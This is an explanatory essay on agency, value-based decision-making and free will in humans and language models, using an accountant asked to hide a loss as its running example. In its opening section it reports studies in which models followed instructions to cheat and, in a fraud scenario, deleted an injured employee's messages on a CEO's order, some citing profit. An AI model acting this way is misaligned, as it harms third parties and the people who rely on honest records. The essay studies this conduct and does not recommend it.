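# Human and machine decisions as value-driven processes, and when an AI system counts as an agent

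## Values, deliberation and agency in people and machines

Agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers call a system an agent if it acts on its own goals and its own picture of the world, and adult humans are the standard example. In recent years companies have built language models, neural networks that produce text one word or word-part at a time, into software that answers customers, writes programs and searches the web. People say this software considers, prefers, decides and refuses, verbs they once used only for people and some animals. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such descriptions are literally true of the software, and some philosophers doubt that they are true of people in quite the way people suppose.

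Suppose a manager asks the company accountant to leave a large loss out of the annual report, because a bank is about to decide on a loan. She would like to keep the manager's goodwill, but after thinking it over she says no, because the bank will rely on the figures. The manager then types the same request to an AI model. The model produces a few lines of reasoning that set the manager's convenience against the harm to the bank, and then it also answers no. An onlooker would say that both weighed the request and refused. What would have to be true for the two refusals to be the same kind of event?

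For both refusals to be value-driven decisions, each refuser would need a lasting preference for reporting honestly over pleasing the manager. Each would also need internal states that are about the loss and the bank, as a belief is about its subject, and its deliberation would have to affect its answer, not merely accompany it. For the refusals to deserve praise, the preference would also have to belong to the refuser in a stronger sense than a dent belongs to a car.

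Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured behaviour close to this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants earned a little money at a sorting task, then told another person or a language model how much of it to declare for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. A similar experiment used die rolls, where a higher reported number meant more money. The people who received instructions to cheat outright carried out roughly 25 to 40% of them, even though refusing cost them money. The four models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and about 95% in the die-roll experiment. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and they complied much less when the instruction ended with a flat prohibition.

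*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) put human advisers and seven models under pressure from investors who wanted to hear good news. The humans said they held back warnings about high-risk investments 15.7 to 25.5% of the time, depending on how strong the signs of fraud were, while the models held them back 0 to 7.9% of the time. The researchers had predicted that the models would hold back warnings more often than the humans.

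Models also differ widely from one another. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, gave 16 models a scenario in which the chief executive of a fictional bank orders the model to delete messages from an employee who has found evidence of fraud and is bleeding in the basement. In ten runs each, four models never complied, seven complied every time, and five complied in some runs but not others. Even two models from the same company, OpenAI, behaved differently. GPT-4.1 deleted the messages in all ten runs, while GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten.

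These experiments don't support a general rule about whether people or machines refuse more often. Even a better count would not show what a system's refusal is. A good lock keeps out most burglars, but nobody thinks it has a view on theft. Explaining what the refusal is requires some vocabulary and some knowledge of how the model works.

### Terms

A value is a standing preference or ranking that guides a system's choices. Values need not be moral. For example, a preference for short reports is a value.

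Reward is different from value, though writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably. Reward is the signal that a training program, or the brain's own learning system, uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. When the accountant was a trainee and caught an error, her supervisor's praise may have set off such a signal, and years of those signals may have left her with a preference for accurate books. That preference is the value, and she can act on it even when no praise is coming.

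Deliberation means comparing options in light of values and beliefs before acting, where the comparison affects the act. So if the accountant made up her mind the moment she heard the request, and spent the next ten minutes finding respectable grounds for her decision, she did not deliberate, even if it felt to her as though she had.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher List (2025) gives a fuller definition of an agent, along the usual lines, as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. He takes beliefs to represent how things are, and desires to represent a state of things to bring about or to rank several such states, so a desire in his sense is close to a value.

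Determinism is the thesis that the complete present state of the world and the laws of nature allow only one future. If it is true, the accountant's refusal was settled before she was born. Compatibilists hold that free choice and responsibility can exist even so, and incompatibilists deny it. The best figures on professional opinion come from *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), which reports a survey sent to 7,685 philosophers in October and November 2020 and completed by 1,785. Of these respondents, 59.2% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism (here, the view that people have free will and determinism is therefore false), and 11.2% the view that there is no free will. Opinion has changed only a little. In a set of about a hundred comparable departments, support for compatibilism was 59.1% in 2009 and 62.8% in 2020, according to the survey's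 results page (PhilPapers, *Free will*).

Under a quarter of the philosophers on the list finished the questionnaire, most of those who did work in the analytic tradition, and the question did not mention machines. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that philosophers' opinions are a guide to the truth. Still, most respondents evidently do not think that determinism alone would take away the accountant's choice. List argues that if compatibilism is right, deterministic hardware does not by itself rule out free will in an AI system either, though he thinks that free will also requires alternatives to choose from.

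Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. Despite its name, it is distinct from acting intentionally, or on purpose. Philosophers disagree about where it comes from. Of the roughly 700 respondents who answered that question in Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 34.7% favoured causal links or function, 15.1% interpretation, 12.6% conscious experience, and the rest something else. If a thought can be about something only through conscious experience, and the model has none, then its lines about the bank are not about anything for the model itself, however well they read. If a good interpretation is enough, the model may rather easily count as having intentionality.

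### Making and running a language model

Developers start with a network whose parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, are random. In pre-training they run it over an enormous body of text. At every point the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, this means reducing the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t as far as possible.

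That formula contains no term for honesty or bookkeeping. The network may still learn a good deal about both, because knowing how reports and banks work helps it predict what people write about them. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that layered networks can hold higher-order patterns, which function somewhat like categories or regularities, on top of simple associations between words. But a model fresh from pre-training would treat the manager's request as a text to continue, and could plausibly continue it with either an honest or a dishonest clerk's reply.

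A further stage of training narrows this down. In the common method, as Rivasseau describes it, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and train the model on their choices. Other AI models can do the judging when there aren't enough people. Usually a second network learns to predict the judges' choices, and its score serves as the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, a process called reinforcement learning. Developers also reward results that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. If the judges preferred answers that kept losses in reports, the model became more likely to refuse requests like the manager's.

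Once training ends, the model ordinarily receives no more reward signals and its parameters stay fixed, although Chai and Railton mention newer methods that keep adjusting a system while it works. When the manager types the request, the model's answer therefore depends on the parameters that training produced, the text of the request, and any standing instructions from the company that runs the service.

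The answer comes out one token at a time. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Without this randomness, the same request should in principle produce the same reply every time. A deterministic world would put the accountant in the same position, so determinism is not a special problem for the machine.

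Many recent models write out reasoning, which developers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, the reasoning can influence the answer, and Chai and Railton report that models do much better on many tasks when they work step by step. But written reasoning does not guarantee a decent conclusion. In Rivasseau's transcripts, several models first described the messages as evidence of fraud and possible violence, then cited the firm's profit as the reason for deleting them.

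To use tools, a model needs one more piece of software, a program that gives it a text description of the available actions and how to request them. When the model's output contains such a request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is done. In Rivasseau's experiment, the tool was a template for sending and deleting messages. A model with the same kind of access to the company's files could do more than decline to hide the loss. It could also look up the ledger or write to the auditors.

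### "AI agents" and agents

The industry sells the arrangement just described, a language model that uses tools over many steps, as an "AI agent". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes how the term has recently spread to all sorts of pipelines that connect language models to tools or data sources, with no agreed definition. The word has a longer history in computer science, which *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) divides into programs that followed fixed rules and formal logic, programs that learned by trial and error, and now systems controlled by a language model.

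*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) contrasts the commercial usage with a philosophical one, in which agency is the exercise of a capacity to act and mental states help to cause the action. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) calls the industry's sense "far more prosaic and watered down" than the one in other scientific literature. A product can therefore be an AI agent in the commercial sense without being an agent in the philosophical sense. The converse could also hold. The model in the accountant case needs no tools to decline, so the commercial label does not apply to it, but that does not settle whether it acted on a goal of its own.

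The two notions can refer to different things. According to *Context Engineering* (2026), the model is only a component, and the agent is the software built around it, including its memory, tools and policies, so the agent persists when a developer swaps the model. But going by Rivasseau's results, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2 and leaving the rest of the software unchanged would take the "same" agent from destroying the evidence every time to calling for help every time. If such a system has any values, they seem to be in the model.

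Chai and Railton treat agency as involving several capacities, each of which a system can have more or less of, and they draw no sharp line between agents and non-agents. They grant a little agency to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room.

### Agency, responsibility, consciousness

Whether a model is an agent, whether it is morally responsible and whether it is conscious are separate questions, but people who write about AI often confuse them. Rivasseau, for instance, writes that some models "consciously chose" to delete the evidence, and explains that they were fully aware of contributing to harm. The transcripts show that the models' output described the harm before the deletion, but they contain no evidence about whether the models experienced anything.

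List defines agency and consciousness separately. He uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, which a creature has if there is something it is like to be that creature. A being could in principle choose and act without experiencing anything, or have experiences without ever choosing. Responsibility requires more than agency. A moral agent can grasp moral reasons and can properly be held responsible for what it does. List thinks it plausible that great apes choose and control their actions, although they largely lack this moral understanding.

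Chai and Railton observe that courts and regulators fine corporations, and sometimes break them up, without assuming that a corporation has a unified mind or moral feelings. This shows that institutions can hold an unconscious thing to account, but it leaves open whether anyone can sensibly resent it.

Chai and Railton distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access consciousness, the ability to represent one's own mental states and use them in thought and action. They see little reason at present to think that AI systems have phenomenal consciousness, but they think a system's model of itself might be a beginning of access consciousness. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, 3.4% of respondents to a question on other minds thought that some AI systems of the day were conscious, and 39.2% thought that some future systems would be. The survey took place about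 two years before the current chatbots appeared.

Whether something is an agent, whether it is responsible and whether it is conscious are separate questions, but the answer to one can depend on the answer to another. A philosopher who holds that only experience can give thoughts a subject will say that an unconscious model has no beliefs and is therefore not an agent. Everyone else can consistently call the accountant a conscious, responsible agent and the model an agent that is neither conscious nor responsible.

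### The positions

There are three main positions. The first is that people and machines both decide by what they value, and both can be agents. The second is that both decide by what they value, but neither owns its values in the way responsibility requires, because the accountant's values came from upbringing and the model's came from training. The third is that machines have no aims at all, so only the accountant refused anything.

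List comes closest to claiming that both can be agents, though he is more interested in the criteria than in judging any current system. He argues with sceptics, among them Derk Pereboom and Robert Sapolsky, who deny that anybody has the control over choices that free will requires. Their position is one way to reach the view that neither refuser owns its values. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports that critics think today's systems have no goals independent of their prompts and may offer only "algorithmic mimicry" of agency.

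Chai and Railton concede part of what that complaint is based on. For now, people mostly set the end goals, as a passenger names the destination of a driverless taxi, and the system works out only the steps on the way. But the accountant's employer also set her the task of producing the annual report, and her own contribution was the refusal.

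## The view that people and machines both decide by value

On this view, the accountant refused because her brain compared the value of refusing with the value of complying, and refusing was worth more. A machine that made the same comparison would be deciding in the same sense. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada defends the claim about people in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026), arguing that they make a very wide range of choices by comparing the expected value of their options. His talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* extends this account to artificial systems. The view can be called valuationism, after the title of his paper *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025).

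In this literature, "value" means a single quantity for how good or bad an option is overall, which is narrower than a standing preference. The accountant's preference for honest books would add to the value of refusing. Expected value accounts for uncertainty by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and summing the results. If she sees a one in ten chance that she will lose her job if she complies, a tenth of that loss counts against complying.

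Most choices involve goods of different kinds. The accountant has to weigh the manager's goodwill against the bank's money and her own reputation. Sripada holds that the brain puts such things on one continuous scale, a "common currency", much as prices let a shopper compare a coat with a train ticket. The scale has to represent how much value each thing has. With only a ranking, she would know that refusing is better, but not whether it is better by enough to outweigh another reason for complying.

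Part of the argument for a common currency is that it is hard to see how a brain could manage without one. It would need a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods. Twenty kinds of goods would need 190 rates, and a change in the value of one good would require revising 19 of them. With a common scale, the brain would track twenty values and revise only one.

The computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton also include this idea in their account of agency. One capacity they list is expectation, in which a system uses its picture of the situation and its goals to give each available behaviour an expected value. Another is decision-making, in which the system selects a behaviour by those values "or other criteria". The last phrase allows for agents that don't choose by expected value.

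### Learning what an action is worth

Reinforcement learning offers the most detailed account of where such values come from. Computer scientists use it to train programs, and neuroscientists use it to model how animals learn. At any moment the learner is in some state and can take certain actions. The accountant's state might be that her manager has just asked her to leave out the loss, and her possible actions are refusing and complying. When she acts, she receives a reward, which is a number that may be zero or negative, and enters a new state.

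A reward function specifies how much reward each outcome brings, and Sripada treats it as capturing the agent's aims. The agent uses experience to form value estimates, which are predictions of the total reward that will follow if she takes a given action in a given state. Her policy is the rule she uses to choose an action in each state.

In the simplest case, where all the reward comes at once, she corrects her estimate after each action like this:

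Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is her value estimate for the action she took, and r is the reward that followed. The prediction error, r − Q, is how much better or worse the outcome was than she expected. The learning rate α determines how far one outcome moves the estimate, from no change at α = 0 to full replacement by the latest reward at α = 1.

She also needs a way to get from estimates to a choice. If she always took the action with the highest estimate, she might never discover that another had become better. Modellers therefore often use the softmax rule, which turns estimates into probabilities:

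P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)), with the sum running over every available action b

The number β determines how closely choices follow the estimates. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the action with the highest estimate approaches 1.

Suppose the accountant's estimates are 1.0 for refusing and 0.5 for complying, and that β = 2. Then exp(2 × 1.0) is about 7.39 and exp(2 × 0.5) is about 2.72, so the probability that she refuses is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. She refuses and nobody thanks her, so r = 0. With α = 0.2, her estimate for refusing drops to 1.0 + 0.2 × (0 − 1.0) = 0.8. The probability that she refuses the next such request is then 0.65.

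After three more refusals without praise, the estimate would fall to 0.41. That is below the 0.5 for complying, so she would be more likely to hide a loss than to report it. This describes a person of principle poorly, because such a person keeps refusing even without praise.

The full version of the rule does better, because it counts what an action leads to as well as what it brings on the day:

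Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The new state is s′, and "max" picks out the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that refusing leads to a clean audit, where her best action has an estimate of 1.2, and that γ = 0.9. Today's reward plus the discounted estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. She had predicted 1.0, so her estimate for refusing rises slightly, to 1.016, even though refusing earned no reward today.

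Honesty may also have become rewarding in itself. Sripada's example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan first enjoys the company of his father and friends, and through it the team itself becomes rewarding. Praise from her old supervisor could have made keeping accurate books rewarding to the accountant in the same way, and her refusals would then bring a reward that nobody else sees. This is plausible, but a theorist who may add an inner reward whenever the outer ones fail to explain a choice can explain any choice. Valuationists therefore need evidence beyond the choices themselves.

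### Evidence from brains

Some of that evidence comes from cells in the midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded these cells in monkeys learning that a signal meant juice. At first the cells fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the connection, the cells fired in a burst at the signal and no longer did so when the expected juice arrived. If the juice didn't come, the cells fired less than usual at the moment it was due.

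The prediction error in the formula is likewise positive when things go better than predicted, zero when they go as predicted, and negative when they go worse. Brain-imaging studies later found that activity in the human ventral striatum, a region that receives signals from these cells, follows prediction errors in many tasks. The cells do not match the formula exactly. Some recordings suggested that their firing rates reflect only outcomes that are better than predicted, and the cells also adjust to the size of the rewards on offer in ways the simple rule does not predict.

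Prediction errors are good evidence that brains learn from reward, but weaker evidence that they choose by comparing values, since a learner could use the same errors to strengthen or weaken habits directly. Researchers have looked for values at the time of choice mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons there while monkeys chose between juices. Some neurons fired according to how much the monkey valued the juice, regardless of the movement needed to get it. Hilke Plassmann and her colleagues scanned hungry people who were bidding for snacks, and found that activity in the same region rose with the amount a person would pay.

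Sripada draws on many imaging studies of this kind and singles out the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Activity in these regions increases with the expected value of what people are shown, whether food, money, attractive faces or even moral outcomes. It also predicts the rates at which people will trade one of these goods for another. One would expect both findings if the brain represents the value of different goods in a common currency.

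However, brains seem to have more than one way of arriving at a value. Suppose that an experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food and then feeds it until it is full. The rat should stop pressing if it works out what the lever will bring and what food is worth to it now, but carry on if it relies on the estimate it stored while hungry. Researchers have found both patterns. Heavily trained rats tend to carry on, but inactivating a small part of the prefrontal cortex makes them sensitive to the food's worth again. An accountant could likewise refuse a request because she pictures the bank relying on the figures, or because she has said no to such requests for twenty years.

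*Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* addresses an apparent conflict between this variety and the idea of one central measure of value. Suppose that one system in the brain assigns option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while another selects B without assigning values. Their outputs can't be compared directly. Sripada answers that the brain can still compare the systems themselves, by how accurate, fast and effortful each has proved, and follow the one with the higher expected value. He cites experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman in which higher stakes led people to plan more, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. If people simply thought harder whenever more money was at stake, they would have planned more in both kinds of task.

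### Choosing without computing value

Economists have long said that people behave *as if* they maximised value. Milton Friedman compared them to an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he had worked out the geometry, although he hasn't. If the accountant's choices are consistent enough, an economist can write down numbers that reproduce them, whether or not anything in her head corresponds to those numbers. Valuationists make the stronger claim that her brain contains such quantities and that they cause her choices.

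In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, the neuroscientists Hayden and Niv (2021) reject the stronger claim as an account of how people normally choose. They allow that a brain can compute values when it needs to but doubt that it usually does. They argue that experimenters have assumed what they set out to show.

Much of their case is about behaviour. Some people reliably prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of values fits that pattern. People also express different values depending on how they are asked. Many choose a gamble with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, yet set a higher selling price on the second. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people construct a preference when they face a choice or a question, rather than consulting a value they already had.

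People can also choose well by using shortcuts, or heuristics. With the priority heuristic, a person compares the options on one feature and moves to the next only if the first doesn't decide the choice. Experiments in which people choose what information to look at suggest that they compare options feature by feature rather than totaling up each option in turn. For example, if an accountant first checks whether a manager's request is lawful and finds that it isn't, she can refuse without working out how much she values the manager's goodwill.

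Hayden and Niv also give the example of a honeybee swarm, which sends out scouts to find a new home. Sites differ in about twenty ways that matter, but each scout checks only three or four of these, and does so poorly. Scouts advertise the sites they like and compete for followers until one site wins. An observer could find signals in the swarm that rise and fall with a site's quality, even though nothing in the swarm has calculated any site's overall value.

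The brain recordings can be read in a similar way. Tremblay and Schultz, who first reported value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, found that the cells fired weakly for an option when the alternative was better and strongly for the same option when the alternative was worse. That looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. But neurons with a limited range of firing rates could also be rescaling to the available options, and some later studies, including work by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, found steadier signals. Researchers now assume some flexibility. Fransen (2026), for example, studies how people's brains compute subjective values as circumstances change in *Neural Dynamics of Adaptive Value Computation in the Human Brain*.

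Rich and Wallis came closer to a direct test. Monkeys chose between pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice, and the researchers could identify the amount on offer from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex more often than chance. But the cells might have been registering four kinds of outcome, as they might register four faces, without placing them on a scale. Hayden and Niv propose testing whether two offers of 0.05 millilitres together produce much the same activity as a single offer of 0.10, as they should if the cells encode value in a true currency. To their knowledge, nobody had tried this.

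They propose that brains often learn a policy directly. In one well-known method, the actor-critic, a component called the critic predicts how much reward to expect from a state, without rating the separate actions. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, a second component, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat it. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always chooses an action that brings the most juice, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

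Two experiments on people fit this proposal. Li and Daw had people choose between two options, then showed them what both would have paid. Someone tracking each option's value would update each estimate using that option's own result. The participants' choices, and activity in their basal ganglia, which include the striatum, suggested that they instead adjusted the two estimates in opposite directions, as though learning which option to favour. Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. When offered the less rewarding option from the first pair and the less punishing option from the second, people tended to choose the latter, which sometimes punished them but had been the better option in its own pair.

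Hayden and Niv overstate their case when they say that value learning cannot explain that mistake. A learner who judged each outcome relative to what usually happens in that situation would also come to rate the milder punishment highly. The result is still evidence against a fixed scale that ranks every reward above every punishment, which is the kind of scale a common currency was supposed to provide.

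### The valuationist reply

Sripada responds to the point about policies by considering how the actor got its weights. During learning, some signal had to register how much better one outcome was than another, for food and safety alike. Sripada says this signal already does everything a common currency should do. Learning by policy uses the currency earlier, so the learner can later act quickly without comparing anything.

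He is right that reward plays this role during learning. But Hayden and Niv's thesis was about what the brain uses when it chooses, and on that point the reply supports much of their view. A brain could use reward to learn without consulting it to choose, just as someone can memorise a route from a map and then walk it without reading the map.

His answer to the inconsistent choices is stronger. He distinguishes between two kinds of theory. Some infer a scale of value from orderly preferences, as economists do, while others describe a mechanism that produces preferences, whether or not they are orderly. Suppose an employer likes two job candidates equally, one for her personality and the other for her work ethic, and picks each half the time. If a third candidate much like the first applies, the employer typically still picks the one with the work ethic half the time, and one of the two similar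 candidates the other half.

Decision field theory, a mathematical model of choice, explains this result with values. The employer's attention shifts at random between the two qualities. When the employer attends to work ethic, one candidate gains on both rivals, and when the employer attends to personality, two candidates gain together. These gains add up on a single scale until one candidate reaches a threshold. A mechanism that uses value can therefore produce inconsistent choices. In this model, though, a candidate's value forms during the choice, which is close to what Lichtenstein and Slovic meant by constructing a preference.

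Sripada concedes more about heuristics. A person using one does not choose directly by the overall value of the options, and he accepts this as an important exception. He adds that people have to choose which heuristic to use, and that they seem to learn this from how good each one's results have been relative to the time it took. Lieder and Griffiths tested a model of this kind against three simpler models in four learning situations, and the results favoured it.

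The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further than Hayden and Niv by denying that any universal scale exists. They propose that people compare options only under some more specific "covering value", which may depend on their goals or state at the time. The accountant could compare refusing and complying as ways of keeping a friend, or as ways of doing her job properly, and there might be no further scale for comparing the two verdicts. Sripada replies that Walasek and Brown's evidence of inconsistency counts only against the economists' kind of theory. That reply addresses the inconsistency but doesn't rule out their proposal as a rival account of what people do.

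Sripada himself describes the evidence as contested and says the view could be false in some areas of psychology and true in others. There is good evidence that people learn from reward and that their brain activity often tracks value, but much less direct evidence that a single scale of value underlies most of their choices.

### Language models

Some programs fit the valuationist description well. DeepMind built AlphaZero to play chess and Go. It learned by playing against itself and, according to Chai and Railton, developed a complex evaluative model of the game. It picks each move using estimates of how good positions are, so value guides its choices in both training and play.

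Language models look similar, because the last step of their computation is also a softmax. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and the probability of a particular token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T), with the sum running over every token j

where T, the temperature, does the job of 1/β. But these scores are not predictions of reward. After the word "New", the token "York" gets a high score because it so often comes next in text, and nobody would conclude that the model thinks highly of York.

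The model's softmax also has no score for refusing or complying, whereas the accountant's had one number for the worth of refusing. A refusal is a string of tokens, and the model could word it in countless ways. If each token of a five-token refusal has a probability of 0.9, that exact refusal has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The model's overall chance of refusing is the sum of the probabilities of every possible wording of a refusal.

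The model also differs in when it receives reward. It normally gets none after training, so the manager's angry reply to a refusal doesn't supply a value for r. One thankless refusal lowered the accountant's chance of refusing from 0.73 to 0.65, but a model that starts each conversation afresh with a 0.73 chance would still have that chance after a thousand thankless refusals.

Training gives the model something close to the directly learned policy that Hayden and Niv describe. Like the actor, the model becomes more likely to repeat what was well rewarded, and the sizes of the rewards matter during training. A trained model that almost always refuses might do so because refusals had scored far higher or because they had scored slightly higher many times, and its probabilities do not necessarily show which. A large network may have learned to represent how good an answer is, but this kind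 of training does not require it to, so researchers would have to look inside the network to find out.

Whether such a model decides by value therefore depends on which part of the valuationist theory is essential. If comparing options by reward during learning is enough, as in Sripada's reply to Hayden and Niv, then a language model trained by reinforcement qualifies. In his talk, Sripada presents such a model's written reasoning as an example of agency that rests on reinforcement learning, although he argues that no such agent, human or artificial, could be truly responsible for what it does. If deciding by value means comparing how good the options are at the time of choosing, training doesn't guarantee that a model does so. People don't do it either when they act from habit or follow the first rule that applies.

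A model could fail the stricter standard and still have values in the ordinary sense of stable preferences. The accountant who has said no for twenty years without thinking about it prefers honest books, and this shows in how she responds to many different requests. Researchers can look for the same consistency in a model's choices, whether or not it computes their value.

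## Whether a determined system can have alternatives

People credit the accountant for refusing partly because they suppose she could have complied. Incompatibilists say that if determinism is true, she could not have complied, just as a model that runs without randomness could not have.

### The Consequence Argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument for that conclusion in his book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* presents it informally. If determinism is true, people's acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before people were born is not up to them, and neither are the laws. So their acts are not up to them either.

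Van Inwagen also gave formal versions. In one of them, P₀ describes the complete state of the world at some moment in the remote past, L states the laws of nature, and P is any truth at all, such as that the accountant refuses. The sign □ means "necessarily", and Np means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. He needs two rules:

- Alpha: from □p, infer Np. Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth, such as 2 + 2 = 4.
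- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq. If nobody has a choice about whether a storm comes, or about whether the harbour floods if it does, then nobody has a choice about the flood.

The argument then takes seven steps:

1. □((P₀ & L) → P), which follows from determinism.
2. □(P₀ → (L → P)), which restates step 1.
3. N(P₀ → (L → P)), from step 2 by Alpha.
4. NP₀, a premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past.
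5. N(L → P), from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL, a premise: nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NP, from steps 5 and 6 by Beta.

No step in van Inwagen's argument depends on what P is about, so P can be the statement that the model's output is a refusal. For a computer, the argument can also be shortened by replacing the remote past with the model's parameters and the request. The accountant could object to the equivalent argument about her brain because her earlier choices helped to shape it, which is why van Inwagen starts before anybody was born. Someone who thinks that determinism rules out choice in a computer but not in a brain would need a premise that holds only for computers, and the argument has none.

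Critics have mostly attacked Beta and the premise about the laws. In *The Consequence Argument*, Uzquiano describes a person who could have flipped a coin yesterday but didn't. She had no control over the fact that it didn't land heads, because she couldn't have made a fair coin land heads, and the same goes for tails. Alpha and Beta together imply that she had no control over the fact that it landed neither heads nor tails, but she did, because she could have flipped it.

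*How to Make Beta Better* recounts that van Inwagen changed his definition of N in response to a problem of this kind. The problem is avoided if Np holds only if p is true in every future open to anybody. A future in which she flips the coin and it lands heads was open to her, so the first premise about the coin is now false, and Beta survives. The Information Philosopher, a website on free will, reproduces a different objection by Ted Warfield. He argues that if incompatibilism is a claim about every possible deterministic world, the premises about the past and the laws must be necessary, not just true.

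Uzquiano's *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* explains a more ambitious reply from David Lewis, who distinguished two meanings of "able to make a law false". The accountant might be able to break a law of nature by her own act, such as by throwing a stapler faster than light. Or she might be able to do something ordinary, such as complying, where it is merely true that if she had done it, the actual laws would not all have held. Lewis agreed that nobody has the first ability, but said that free will requires only the second. An incompatibilist will ask how she could have even the second ability, given how things actually stood. To answer, a compatibilist has to explain what "could have complied" means.

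### What she would have done

The traditional explanation is that "the accountant could have complied" means she would have complied if she had chosen to, and would have chosen to if her reasons had been suitably different. Both conditionals can be true even if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this approach can also explain why the future seems open and the past fixed. Causes come before their effects, so her deliberation can influence the next report but not the last one.

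A researcher can test the conditional on a language model, but not on the accountant, who cannot be returned to the same moment with one fact changed. The researcher can keep the model's parameters fixed, rewrite the request so that the loss properly belongs in next year's report, and see whether the model now agrees to leave it out of this year's.

The conditional can be true of somebody who plainly had no alternative. A clerk may be so terrified of his manager that he cannot choose to refuse, yet it may still be true that he would have refused if he had chosen to. Compatibilists therefore exclude cases of compulsion, and add that a free person is able to examine her reasons and change them. But this uses "able" to explain ability, and the incompatibilist can ask whether she was able to change her reasons given the actual past.

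Two computer scientists instead asked how a machine that has to decide should represent its options. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, treats the world as a set of connected machines that send each other signals. To find out what one machine can do, McCarthy (2000) in effect disconnects its outputs and lets an outsider send any signals in their place. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of those signals would do so, even if the machine will never send that sequence.

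McCarthy's example has three machines, each of which starts at 0. Machine 2 adds the signals it receives to its own number, which never goes down. Machine 1 first sends a 2, so machine 2 goes straight from 0 to 2 and will never be at 1. Machine 1 can put machine 2 at 1, because a signal of 1 would have done that, but it won't. Machine 3 can't, because machine 1's signal takes the total past 1 whatever machine 3 sends. The whole system is deterministic, yet there is a real difference between what machine 1 won't do and what machine 3 can't do. McCarthy credits the phrase "I can, but I won't" to Sarah McCarthy, aged four.

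What counts as possible depends on where one divides the system. If McCarthy puts the division between a person's body and the world, he gets the odd result that she can jump over a building, since some motion of the joints would achieve it. If he puts it where nerve signals reach the muscles, she can no longer do that, but she can ride a unicycle without ever having learned. If he puts it further in, between her decisions and her knowledge, he gets the ordinary answer that she can't dial the president's secret number because she doesn't know it. McCarthy thinks several of these notions of possibility are useful and none is the only correct one.

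Likewise, a cut at a language model's text output would imply that the model can type any password in the world, since every password is a string of characters. A sensible account of the model's options would have to reflect what it has learned, and researchers know much less about where to make that cut.

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, describes a simple planning program that begins with the present state and works out which states its actions would lead to, and which states further actions would lead to from there. It labels all of these "reachable". If one of them is the goal, the program has a plan. Yudkowsky suggests that people's sense that they *could* do something comes from a similar label in their own planning.

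Before the program can rank refusing and complying, it has to work out what would follow from each, including the one it will reject. Until it has finished, nothing in it records which one it will choose. Only one of these options will ever happen. So Yudkowsky accepts both that he could jump off a cliff if he wanted to and that it is physically impossible that he will.

A reader of his post objected that one might as well say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit if it wanted to. But Mars contains no process that compares orbits and moves the planet to the best one, whereas a planner acts on the result of its comparison. This explains well why a deterministic chooser needs to consider several options and isn't mistaken in doing so. It doesn't refute van Inwagen, who can agree that people who deliberate must treat several options as open and still deny that more than one is open.

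### Possibility at different levels

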